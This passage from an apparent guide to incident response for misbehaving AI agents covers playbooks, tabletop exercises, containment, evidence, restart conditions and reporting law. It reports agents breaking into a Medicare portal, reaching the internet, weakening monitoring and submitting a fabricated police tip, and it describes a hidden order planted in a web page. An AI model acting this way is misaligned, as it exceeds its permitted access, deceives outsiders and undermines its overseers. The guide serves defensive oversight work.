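| 0 | Automatic controls | Freeze the run, block its traffic, refuse its credentials and page the responder |
| 5 | Security responder | Check the gateway's log. If traffic continues, disconnect the whole sandbox cluster without asking anyone |
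| 10 | Security responder | Set the severity level. For a major or critical incident, call the commander, or the deputy if the commander doesn't answer within two minutes. Open a conference call and a written log on systems that agents can't reach |
| 15 | Training lead | Pause runs of the same model on similar tasks, and keep the frozen run's results out of any update to the weights |
| 20 | Security lead | List every service, credential and other run that the agent touched. Suspend the credentials and freeze any linked runs |
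| 30 | Safety lead | Read the transcript from the last action that was clearly in scope. Write down the agent's instructions, what it did and any text that may have come from an attacker |
| 40 | Commander | Confirm or change the level. If an outside party may be affected, start the notification playbook now |
| 60, then hourly | Commander | Send a written update with the known facts, the open questions, each person's next task and the time of the next update |

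For a near-miss or a minor incident, the responder can stop after minute 10 and hand the case to the run's owner. Nobody deletes the frozen machine, whatever the incident's severity.

The commander declares the agent contained once four statements are true:

- The run is frozen.
- Every service refuses its credentials.
- The team has checked all linked runs and frozen any that took part.
- No unmonitored copy of the model is running.

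The team then moves on to the procedures for evidence and restart.

If disconnecting the cluster fails, the commander tells the data centre's staff to cut the power and calls the government contact listed in the plan, because the company may need help with an agent it can't stop. Somani and colleagues recommend developing comprehensive emergency response protocols for loss of control, which could disrupt essential services well beyond the developer.

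### A tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, the people named in the plan talk through an invented incident while a facilitator gives them updates. The exercise is cheap and safe because it touches no live systems. It shows whether people know their roles, but only a live test can show whether the stop button works. In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. According to O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)*, Google's engineers often re-create their own past incidents in a game they call the Wheel of Misfortune.

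A 90-minute exercise for the playbook above could run like this:

1. At the start, it is 2:10 on a Sunday morning. An agent has used a password from an old log file to sign in to a test server. One responder is on duty, and the other players wait outside until that person calls them.
2. After 10 minutes, the control panel reports that the run is frozen, but the gateway's log still shows traffic.
3. After 25 minutes, the owner of the training run phones. The model is due in four days, and the owner wants an hour to prove that the alarm is false.
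4. After 40 minutes, a small company writes to the press office that somebody is attacking its server from the operator's network.
5. After 60 minutes, the safety lead finds a hidden order in a web page that the agent read.
6. After 75 minutes, the commander has to leave and hand over to the deputy.

The second step tests whether the responder trusts the gateway over the control panel. In the third step, the responder should refuse because the plan already settles the question. The hidden order in the fifth step changes the classification and perhaps the reports, but it doesn't justify releasing the agent.

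An observer records a few numbers:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Time from the first alert to an order to stop | Under 5 minutes |
| People the responder asks for permission to stop | None |
| Time until everyone on the call can name the commander | Under 15 minutes |
| Time from the outside company's message until the commander hears of it | Under 15 minutes |
| Tasks without an owner, and phone numbers that don't work | None |

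The facilitator can test the severity table separately by giving eight people the same short case and asking each to write down a level without discussing it. If six write "major" and two write "minor", only 16 of the 28 pairs agree, or 57 percent. Agreement this low usually means a trigger is vague, and rewording it will probably help more than extra training.

Little published evidence shows how well incident-response exercises prepare people for agents that misbehave. CISA's first exercise on AI incidents brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry. According to SecurityWeek, CISA wanted to test the participants' procedures and find better ways to share information. That exercise and a later one informed the 2025 collaboration playbook. But the first exercise dealt with cybersecurity incidents, so its results may not carry over to an agent that sends unauthorised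 messages or payments without compromising any system. Participants in NIST's 2026 workshop discussed tabletop exercises on agent failures, which would add to the evidence if the organisers published their results.

If the same experienced commander leads every exercise, the operator learns little about how it would respond without them, so the facilitator should sometimes declare that person unreachable. The operator should repeat the exercise at least twice a year and whenever it gives agents much wider access. Each exercise should end with a short list of changes to the plan, each with an owner and a due date, and the next exercise should begin by checking whether the owners made them.

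## Containing an incident, keeping the evidence and restarting

Freezing a run takes seconds but may not end the incident. Before the freeze, the agent or intruder may have copied a password, scheduled a job for the following night or started a second copy of the model. Responders have to find these without destroying the records needed to work out what happened.

### The first hour, day and week

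In the first hour, responders limit what the agent or intruder can still do:

1. **Stop the runs.** Every later step takes minutes, and an agent can act every second. Stopping first also protects against malware that reacts to a revoked token, as Tensorlake's could.
2. **Revoke credentials and end sessions.** A program that the agent started on another company's service is beyond the operator's firewall, but it loses its access when the service refuses its credential. Responders have to end open sessions separately, because some services check a credential only at sign-in.
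3. **Cut network routes.** Blocking traffic at the gateway stops anything still running on the platform from using a revoked token that hasn't expired, or a credential nobody knows about.
4. **Isolate the weights and checkpoints.** Responders make the storage read-only and switch off automatic deletion. Suppose the storage system deletes checkpoints after seven days and the trouble began six days ago. The last checkpoint from before the incident then has less than a day left.

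The second step is to contain the agent by restricting its permissions instead of isolating its machine. NIST's workshop report lists this approach among the areas that need more attention, according to ExecutiveGov.

For the rest of the first day, responders look for anything that could restart the incident. Security engineers call this persistence, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the example of planted code that reopens access later. Responders compare the platform's accounts, keys, scheduled jobs, firewall rules and build scripts with the approved versions. They should review changes starting at least several days before the first known bad action, because there may have been earlier ones.

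Operators need two searches to find copies of the model. The first checks storage and network logs for large reads and transfers. The second compares every busy processor with the scheduler's approved jobs, which can reveal a copy running unmonitored. NIST, NSA and CISA also tell operators to map possible persistence on external systems, which matters because agents in the British test left accounts and instructions on a public website.

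Responders then replace every credential the agent could have read, even if no log shows that the agent used it. Saul lists six kinds of credentials that AI systems create and that never appear in responders' inventories: service accounts, API keys, OAuth tokens, trust between agents, pipeline credentials and orchestration secrets. Responders should replace credentials from a clean machine after the search, since a hidden job could steal the new ones too.

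In the first week, engineers rebuild any machine on which the agent or intruder had administrator rights, because an administrator can change almost anything and investigators find only what they think to look for. They start from signed images made before the incident and check the firmware, which reinstalling the operating system doesn't replace. They restore the identity system and logging first, then the gateway, and the sandboxes last, so that no agent runs until the services that limit and record it are running.

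SANS, which sells security training, argues that defenders facing an automated attacker sometimes have to rebuild instead of investigating fully. After the July incident, the defenders rebuilt about a third of their environment. Rebuilding first is sensible if engineers save a copy of each disk beforehand. Otherwise, they may never learn how the attacker got in, and the new machines may have the same flaw.

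### Speed against evidence, secrecy and service

Cutting a machine's power erases its memory, which may hold the only copy of a decryption key or of a program that was never written to disk. Freezing the machine preserves the memory and prevents further harm while responders save it, which takes about 17 minutes for two terabytes at two gigabytes a second. If the freeze fails while weights are leaving or an agent is attacking someone else's server, responders should cut the power and accept the loss of the memory, though they will still have the gateway's log.

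Confidential computing makes it harder to collect evidence from a program's memory, because the encryption blocks investigators as well as intruders. An operator that uses it should have the protected program send records to outside storage while it runs. Saved memory can contain passwords and model weights, so it needs the same protection as the model.

Secrecy matters most with a human intruder. If responders close one of an attacker's five ways in, the attacker learns that somebody is watching and may hide in the other four or destroy evidence. Experienced responders therefore sometimes watch quietly until they have found every way in, then close them all at once. But an automated attacker can do far more than a human one while responders watch. The commander should allow watching only if the attacker can't reach the weights or any outside party, and should set a deadline for it.

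Waiting makes little sense with the operator's own agents. The operator knows which runs it started and can freeze them all at once, so none can react. If responders instead revoke one credential and let the agent keep running, it may look for a way around the refusal.

Taking a model offline can hurt the people who use it, and Saul says improvised containment sometimes causes more damage than the attacker. Stopping an agent can corrupt data that other systems depend on, and returning to an older model can break services built around the newer one. Saul recommends deciding beforehand who may accept which business losses. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), includes a sample division of duties in which the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and lawyers advise.

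A tested fallback makes the choice easier. CoSAI suggests replacing the model with a safe earlier copy, but a copy trained on the same poisoned data may have the same fault. For urgent services, a model from another family or a simple form that a person processes is a safer fallback.

### Three kinds of incident, three responses

| Decision | Outside attacker | Stolen model | Misbehaving agent |
|---|---|---|---|
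| First move | Isolate the affected machines, then revoke all the attacker's known credentials together | Cut the route by which the weights are leaving | Freeze the run and similar runs |
| May responders watch first? | Briefly, if weights and outsiders are out of reach | No | No |
| Evidence to save first | Memory of the affected machines, sign-in records | Size and time of each transfer, and which checkpoint it contained | Full action record and exact model version |
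| What to search for | Other ways in | Further copies, and decryption keys that left with the files | Messages to other runs, new accounts and jobs, unmonitored copies |
| What rebuilding servers fixes | Most of the damage to the platform | The way out, but not the loss | The servers, but not the behaviour |
| Main condition for restarting | Nobody can still use the old access | The same route no longer works for any model | The limits hold even if the agent tries again |

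An operator can't contain a stolen copy of a model. Encrypting the originals with a new key doesn't protect files the thief already has, so investigators need to find out whether the old key also leaked. If it did, the operator should assume the thief can run the model without filters. The thief can also use the copy to practise attacks on the public version, so the operator should retest the filters on every service that uses the same weights.

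If responders can't yet tell which kind of incident they face, they should make the first moves in all three columns, because none of these moves prevents the others.

### Evidence that ordinary investigations lack

After an ordinary break-in, investigators collect disks, memory and network logs. To explain what an agent did, they also need to know which model was running and everything it had read.

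| Evidence | Question it answers | How an operator can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, identified by a hash of the weights | Which model acted? | A new version replaces it under the same name |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and filter settings | What limits did the agent have? | Somebody edits the prompt to fix the problem |
| Full action record, including messages to other agents | What did the agent do, and in what order? | The log keeps summaries or shortens long entries |
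| Tool outputs | What did the agent see after each action? | The log has the request but not the reply |
| Retrieved documents | Did somebody else's text direct the agent? | The web page changes |
| Memory contents (notes the agent keeps between tasks) | Did an earlier task affect this one? | The agent overwrites its notes |
| Random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's random choices) | How closely can engineers repeat the run? | Nobody recorded them |
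| Training configuration, including data and grading program | Could training have taught the behaviour? | Engineers change the grading program before the next run |

Saul tells responders that evidence nobody collected before the incident doesn't exist. Suppose Maya's agent posts a settings file online. The action record shows the upload, but not whether a bug report told the agent to do it. If the log omitted the report's text and the report's author has since deleted it, investigators may never know whether this was a hijacking or a control incident.

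According to The Vanguard USA, the federal practices call for operators to preserve the weights and the training, evaluation and deployment environments as far as needed for the investigation. Storing a checkpoint takes few resources compared with training it. Preserving a whole cluster ties up many machines, so an operator can keep the affected sandbox and its helper services and reuse the rest.

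Investigators should hash each item, copy it to write-once storage and record who handled it. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) warns of new evidence that AI-assisted intruders can tamper with forensic records. An operator with hashes from before the break-in can prove that a file is unchanged, rather than say only that it found no sign of tampering.

A company that uses another company's model can't hash the weights itself. It should immediately ask the provider to keep the exact model version, the filter settings and the server's logs, and its contract should require the provider to do so.

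### Why a rerun can turn out differently

A language model generates text one small piece at a time. Each time, it calculates the probability of every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Even a small chance of a different choice at each step adds up over a long task. If an agent has a 99 percent chance of repeating its original choice at each of 200 steps when the task is rerun, it has only a 13 percent chance of repeating all of them.

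Using the same random seed helps but may not be enough to reproduce a run. Processors round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group requests, and a tiny difference can change which option the model picks when two are nearly tied. The environment also changes. By the time engineers rerun Maya's agent, somebody has patched the package server, and the other agents that left messages there are gone.

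Investigators can test what led an agent to cross its limit by replaying the recorded tool outputs up to the step before it did so. They then let the model continue from there many times, in a sealed sandbox with imitation services. Suppose a note in the agent's memory said that network blocks were usually mistakes. The agent tries to get around the block in 30 of 100 continuations with the note and in 4 of 100 without it. The note clearly made the behaviour more likely, but it wasn't the only cause, because the agent sometimes did this without it.

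If none of the 100 continuations shows the behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent (at 95 percent confidence). On a platform with 10,000 similar runs a day, that could mean 300 incidents a day.

A finding of cause should give rates and conditions so that others can check it, as in "The memory note raised attempts from 4 to 30 percent in this task" rather than "The agent became confused." Investigators should treat the agent's own explanation as a hypothesis to test, because a model can give a plausible account that has little to do with what drove its choice.

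Sometimes the cause of an incident stays unknown for a while. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's coding agents weakened the monitoring of other AI work. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet and planned to resample how agents continue from the same point.

### AI tools for investigators

The defenders in the July incident had to reconstruct about 20,000 commands. One person reading each command for 30 seconds would need 167 hours, or about 21 working days, to read them all once. An AI model can sort them into a first timeline much faster.

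But a commercial model may refuse to help, because attack code and stolen passwords look the same to a safety filter whether an investigator or a criminal submits them. SANS says such refusals were the most common theme in security leaders' questions at a debrief on the July incident. It recommends arranging a substitute model before an incident, because getting new computing capacity approved and running can take weeks.

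Most organisations don't need to buy their own processors for this. SANS advises them to rent capacity for a model whose weights anyone can download, and to connect it through software that also works with other models, so the team can switch without rebuilding its tools if one provider refuses. The team should check the substitute for hidden behaviour before relying on it. The defenders in July acknowledged they had not yet done this.

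A model might omit the dangerous part from a summary without saying so, which is harder to notice than a refusal and would leave a gap in the investigators' timeline. Teams can test for this by giving each tool the logs of an old incident they already understand fully. They should also ask their main provider in advance what it offers verified defenders.

Investigators who use AI tools to analyze evidence need to restrict them as they would any other agent. The tool should work on copies of the evidence and have no internet access beyond its connection to the model, because logs can contain hostile instructions. Staff should remove any passwords that still work before sending anything to an outside provider. Every timeline entry should point to the original log line so that a person can check the important ones. If the incident involves the operator's own model, the tool should use a different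 model.

### When the fault may be in the weights

A clean rebuild replaces the servers, but it doesn't change what a model has learned. If engineers load the same weights onto new machines and give the agent the same task and tools, it may well do the same thing again. The operator can roll the model back, retrain it, restrict it or retire it.

**Rolling back** means returning to a checkpoint from before the model learned the behaviour. If the behaviour persists once learned, engineers can find that checkpoint by testing the middle one, discarding half the range and repeating. For 64 checkpoints, this takes six tests. If the behaviour appears in 2 percent of runs, each test needs about 149 runs, or roughly 900 in all. Rolling back is quick, but the model will probably learn the behaviour again in further training unless engineers first fix the data or the grading program.

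**Retraining** starts from an earlier point that the operator trusts, with the suspect data removed. It can cost as much as the original run. CoSAI also suggests using material from the incident in later training so that the model learns not to repeat it. This may work, but the model might learn only to avoid the exact case in the training examples, or to hide the behaviour from the grader. Engineers should therefore test the model on tasks that were not used in training.

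**Restricting** a model means removing the tools or network access that made its behaviour harmful, without changing its weights. A model that misuses passwords can still summarise documents in a sandbox that has no passwords in it. This is the fastest option, and often the right one while investigators look for the cause. It fails if somebody later restores the tools without knowing why they were removed, so the access policy should include the restriction and the reason for it.

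**Retiring** a model means nobody trains or serves it again. The operator cancels its credentials, blocks the cluster from loading its weights and keeps one sealed copy for investigators. The operator must also find the model's descendants, such as models that started from its checkpoints or were trained on its outputs, because they may have picked up the same behaviour.

OpenAI chose not to resume training the model that went online in September 2026. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the reward signal in that run had correctly penalised the behaviour but had not prevented it. This is a reason to doubt plans that rely only on stronger penalties, though it is only one case and further training might have removed the behaviour.

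For a minor incident with a known cause, rolling back and fixing the grader is usually enough. If a model attacked outsiders or interfered with its monitors and nobody can explain why, the operator should restrict it at once, and retire it if no one finds the cause. A company that has spent heavily on the model will be reluctant to do either, so people whose release depends on the model shouldn't make the decision.

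### Conditions for restarting

The operator should write down the restart conditions before anyone starts arguing about the date. A reasonable set is:

- A harmless test program sets off each monitor, and the alert reaches a person.
- The program's actions appear in the protected logs from every layer.
- Its requests to addresses outside the allowlist fail, and so do its attempts to use permitted services as a way out.
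- The automatic stop ends the program. When staff disable that stop, the backup ends it.
- Responders have finished the search for copies, accounts and scheduled jobs.
- Investigators understand the cause, or the new limits would hold even if the agent behaved the same way again.
- A named executive approves the restart in writing and states the remaining risk.

The sixth condition allows a restart when the cause is unexplained, because some operators would otherwise wait forever or, more likely, accept a weak explanation so they could restart. Restarting without a known cause is still demanding. If nobody knows why an agent looked for a way onto the internet, the operator has to assume that every similar agent will do the same, and show that the attempts fail.

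The executive who signs the approval should have the power to refuse and should not be responsible for the release date. The approval should cover named workloads and expire after, say, 30 days, so that it doesn't extend unnoticed to a stronger model.

Work should also restart in stages. In August 2026, OpenAI ran smaller training jobs and evaluations while its largest planned run stayed on hold, according to Help Net Security. A small run can expose a failed safeguard while fewer agents are active and staff can watch them closely.

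### How OpenAI's September pause ended

OpenAI's September pause shows how these conditions work during a real incident. Its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe enough to run, assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption proved false on 20 September, when an agent reached an outside chatbot. Monitoring did detect the access, but the automatic stop failed, which caused operational confusion, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).

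The pause covered all training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models. Before ending it, the company required more red-teaming, meaning deliberate attacks on its own defences, and confirmation that it had closed the gap.

The red-teaming found problems that a simple repair would have missed, including a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. An operator that had installed every available update would still have had the flaw.

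OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without live internet access, and had also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems by then, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Those improvements were essential, but neither of the two published conditions mentioned the failed stop or required an explanation of why the model had looked for a way out. OpenAI abandoned that model, but other models may have learned the same behaviour.

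The larger weakness is that OpenAI set the conditions, ran the tests and judged the results itself. As Exame notes, the conclusion that the protections are sufficient is OpenAI's own. Outside checks were incomplete elsewhere too. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. As of October, they had still not verified the fixes OpenAI said it had made to its production safeguards.

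Eleven days may be too short for a full outside audit, but it is long enough for an independent tester to repeat the most important test. The tester would start a harmless program in the repaired environment, have it try the route that failed, and time how long the automatic stop takes to end it.

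## Reporting to authorities and warning those affected

Repairing a platform can take weeks, but some laws require organisations to report an incident within days or hours. Most of these laws cover either cyberattacks on companies or AI products that harm people. An AI agent that breaks into a third party's server during a test fits neither case well, and the server's owner may have more to report than the agent's developer.

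### Who must report, and how soon

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU also requires incident reports under NIS2, its cybersecurity directive for important sectors, and DORA, its regulation for financial firms. In the US, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models. At the federal level, CIRCIA, a 2022 law, covers critical infrastructure, and a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule covers listed companies.

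| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | First deadlines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident involving the model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Applies since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
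| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the national market surveillance authority | A serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | High-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as health, energy and cloud computing, to the national cybersecurity authority or response team | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 | National laws were due in October 2024 |
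| DORA, Article 19 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, to their supervisor | A major IT incident | 4 hours after the firm classes it as major, and at most 24 hours after it becomes aware | Applies since January 2025 |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to California's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery | In force since January 2026 |
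| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to an office in New York's financial regulator | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| CIRCIA | Organisations in critical infrastructure, to CISA | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours | Binding once CISA's final rule takes effect |
| SEC Form 8-K | Listed companies, in a public filing | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | 4 business days after the company decides that it does | In force since December 2023 |

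Article 55 only requires reports "without undue delay". The deadlines in the first row come from the Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they meet the law, though they can show it in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises. Under the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), an incident is resolved only when the developer has repaired the harm where possible and dealt with the wider risk from the model, so patching a server would not be enough.

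Article 73 matters less to the operator of a test platform. The Digital Omnibus, an EU amendment, moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duty to report, originally due to start in August 2026, should have little practical effect before those dates. For AI in medical devices, which have their own safety reporting, the article requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 expressly excludes the separate duty in Article 55, so a developer can't rely on it for both.

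California's trigger is narrow. A critical safety incident means one of four things:

- somebody gets at the weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, such as mass casualties, causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

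If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Under this wording, the developer usually doesn't have to report a break-in that hurts nobody, even if the agent ignored every limit its operator set.

CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final CIRCIA rule, so a company should confirm the rule's status before relying on that row. A Senate bill would also require the Pentagon's big AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

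### When the clock starts

Nearly all these deadlines start when somebody learns of the incident, so a developer that doesn't know its agent broke into a server isn't yet late. Under the Code, the deadline starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. New York and CIRCIA use a lower threshold, a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. A victim covered by NIS2 has to act once it knows of a significant incident, even if it doesn't know who or what caused it.

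It is hard to tell when a reporting deadline starts if someone dismissed the first alarm. Suppose a monitor flags an outside connection on Monday, a responder closes the alert as harmless, and a second look on Friday shows that it was a break-in. The developer will say it became aware on Friday, but a regulator could argue for Monday. The developer should therefore record when the alert arrived, when anyone first suspected an incident and when somebody confirmed it, and should count the deadline from the first suspicion.

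Counting the reporting deadline from when a developer learns of an incident has a weakness, because a developer that never reviews its old logs never has to report what is in them. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents, including in media reports and incident databases, and to give outsiders a way to report them. Counting from when the harm occurs would be worse, since a developer could miss the deadline before it had any chance of knowing about the harm.

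### One break-in, several deadlines

In a hypothetical case, a Californian developer sells a model in Europe, has signed the Code and is testing a version with its safeguards off. On 1 March 2027, an agent in the test enters the order system of a medium-sized European company that makes hospital devices. It gains administrator rights and copies files that include patients' names. Nobody notices until 10 March, when the developer reviews old transcripts. The developer confirms the break-in at 9:00 and phones the company, which finds traces of it by noon.

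| Duty | Does it apply? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier, NIS2 early warning | Probably, because an intruder with those rights could have stopped deliveries | 11 March, noon |
| Supplier, NIS2 fuller notice | As above | 13 March, noon |
| Supplier, EU data protection law (GDPR) | Yes, unless the breach is unlikely to put the patients at risk | 13 March, noon |
| Developer, Code of Practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 March |
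| Developer, RAISE Act | Only if somebody was hurt or the model deceived its developer in the way the law describes | 13 March, 9:00 |
| Developer, SB 53 | As above | 25 March |
| Developer, SEC | Only if it is listed and the incident matters to investors | 4 business days after it decides so |
| Either company, Article 73 | No, because the agent isn't a high-risk system on the market | None |
| Either company, DORA | No, because neither is a financial firm | None |

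The supplier did nothing wrong, but it has the first deadline, about a day after a phone call from a stranger. Its final NIS2 report is due a month after the fuller notice. If it holds the patients' files for a hospital, it must also tell the hospital without undue delay, and the hospital makes the data protection report.

Small changes to the facts would change the reporting deadlines. If the supplier had noticed strange sign-ins on 4 March, its reporting period under NIS2 would have started then, and it would have reported an unknown intruder first and added the agent's involvement later. If the agent had seriously disrupted a hospital's work, the developer would have had two days to report under the Code instead of five. If the agent had also disrupted the supplier's bank, the bank would have had to report within hours under DORA.

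The entry for the Code is "probably" partly because coverage depends on whether the model has been on sale. The Code treats versions of a model with few or no safeguards as part of that model, so it covers such a version of a product already on sale. Whether it covers a model that has never been on sale is a harder legal question, because the AI Act exempts much research and testing before a product reaches the market. A developer would be wise to report anyway, since the hospital supplier has the same problem whichever version broke in.

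### The Medicare portal

Australia's experience in 2026 shows where the time goes. An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Officials released almost 100 pages of correspondence in November, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct the sequence:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
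|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator hear of it | 92 |
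| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

Other reports date the breach to 18 June, which gives the 84-day delay in notification that critics usually cite. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026). He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

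OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that it found the agent's activity during a broad review begun after the July attack on Hugging Face. It said its models had been trying to look up answers to questions about Australia and "took actions we did not intend". The company found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, but said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

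A review of billions of old runs is a fair explanation for much of the first 54 days. It explains the next 29 less well, because the security team had already recorded the incident by then. If the Code's five-day deadline had applied from 12 August, it would have passed on 17 August.

The remaining delay was on the Australian side. At 2:42 a.m., OpenAI had emailed a report of a "security vulnerability" to an address meant for tips from the public. The email explained fairly clearly what the agent had done and offered a briefing and evidence, but staff did not read it for almost 36 hours. More than a week then passed before it reached the people who coordinate the response to national incidents.

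### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description, which it had made up. Anthropic found this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. (One local outlet, PhillyVoice, in *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026), dates the tip to 28 July, which would make it 62 days.)

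Anthropic explained that the model had been inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic stopped the automated process and added a check for future tests.

The tip went to a spam folder, and no investigator saw it. Anthropic said this and its other cases had minimal real-world impact. The police still had good reason to call the delay unacceptable. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent those weeks on a false lead, and only Anthropic could have told them that the witness didn't exist. The police department's own logs might not have shown anything that looked like an intrusion, because the model used the form as any visitor could.

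No deadline in the first table clearly applies to this case, which involved no stolen data, broken server or injury. The same is true of the 20 incomplete visa applications that an Anthropic agent filed with the US State Department, described in *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026). The agencies' voluntary practices fit such cases better than the binding laws do, because the practices list unauthorised messages to outsiders as an example of a control incident.

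### What to tell a victim

Under the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, according to the National Law Review. That includes third parties whose systems the agent only passed through. For example, if an agent used a small web host's server to reach a hospital supplier, the operator should warn both. Operators should also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders.

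A useful first notice fits on a page:

- the system the agent entered, and when, with the time zone;
- what it read, changed or left behind;
- the accounts and network addresses it used, so that the victim can search its logs;
- the flaw it used, so that the victim can close it;
- what the developer doesn't know yet;
- a named person who will answer the phone at any hour.

The subject line of the notification email should say that the developer's agent entered the recipient's system, since "vulnerability" suggests a routine tip from a researcher. The developer should also phone the recipient, and should contact the national cybersecurity agency if nobody confirms receipt within a few hours. It can send transcripts once staff have removed other victims' data and any passwords that still work.

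A TechRadar contributor advises victims to treat the event as an ordinary intrusion and report it to CISA, the police and the platforms whose services the agent abused.

### Sharing what the law doesn't require

A company can also report events voluntarily when no law requires it to. The October practices ask operators to send these reports to two government centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA, after making any compulsory reports. The agencies want to hear about near-misses as well as incidents. A voluntary report should focus on the unauthorised actions and the reasons for them, since a list of compromised machines does little to explain why an agent targeted them.

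Companies share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum's slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish this voluntary sharing from mandatory reporting. Mandatory reports go one way, from a company to an authority, within a fixed time after an incident, so that the authority can oversee the industry. Voluntary sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and is meant to help everyone learn. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting.

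Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information about weaknesses in models, threats against models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An agent that leaves its sandbox because the task looked impossible doesn't clearly belong to any of these categories, though the flaw it used might. It would be sensible to add a category for control incidents.

In the earlier near-miss, an agent finds an administrator's password in a log file but runs out of time to use it. No rule in the first table clearly requires a report, but another developer who learned that agents search log files for passwords could check its own logs that afternoon.

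Near-misses are hard to collect because people disagree about what counts as one. The Code of Practice uses the term for a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The agencies' definition is less strict and requires only a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. *Close Calls in Cyberspace*, by van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, points out that the category is unclear even in ordinary cybersecurity. It proposes four types, based partly on whether a person or a system stopped the attack. That detail is worth recording on an AI platform too, because if people keep stopping agents at the last moment, the automatic controls are weaker than the low number of incidents implies.

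The Forum's slides warn against information-sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. An engineer who writes to a colleague at another company that "we think our agent got into a supplier's system" has also created a dated record of what the company believed. Some companies will respond by sharing less, but it is better to have a lawyer check each draft the same day and to treat the legal reporting period as started if the facts call for it.

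### How early to tell the public

Where appropriate, the agencies favour telling the public as early as feasible. Early disclosure lets people who haven't heard from the developer search their records before they delete old logs. It also lets other developers look for the same mistake before it hurts somebody.

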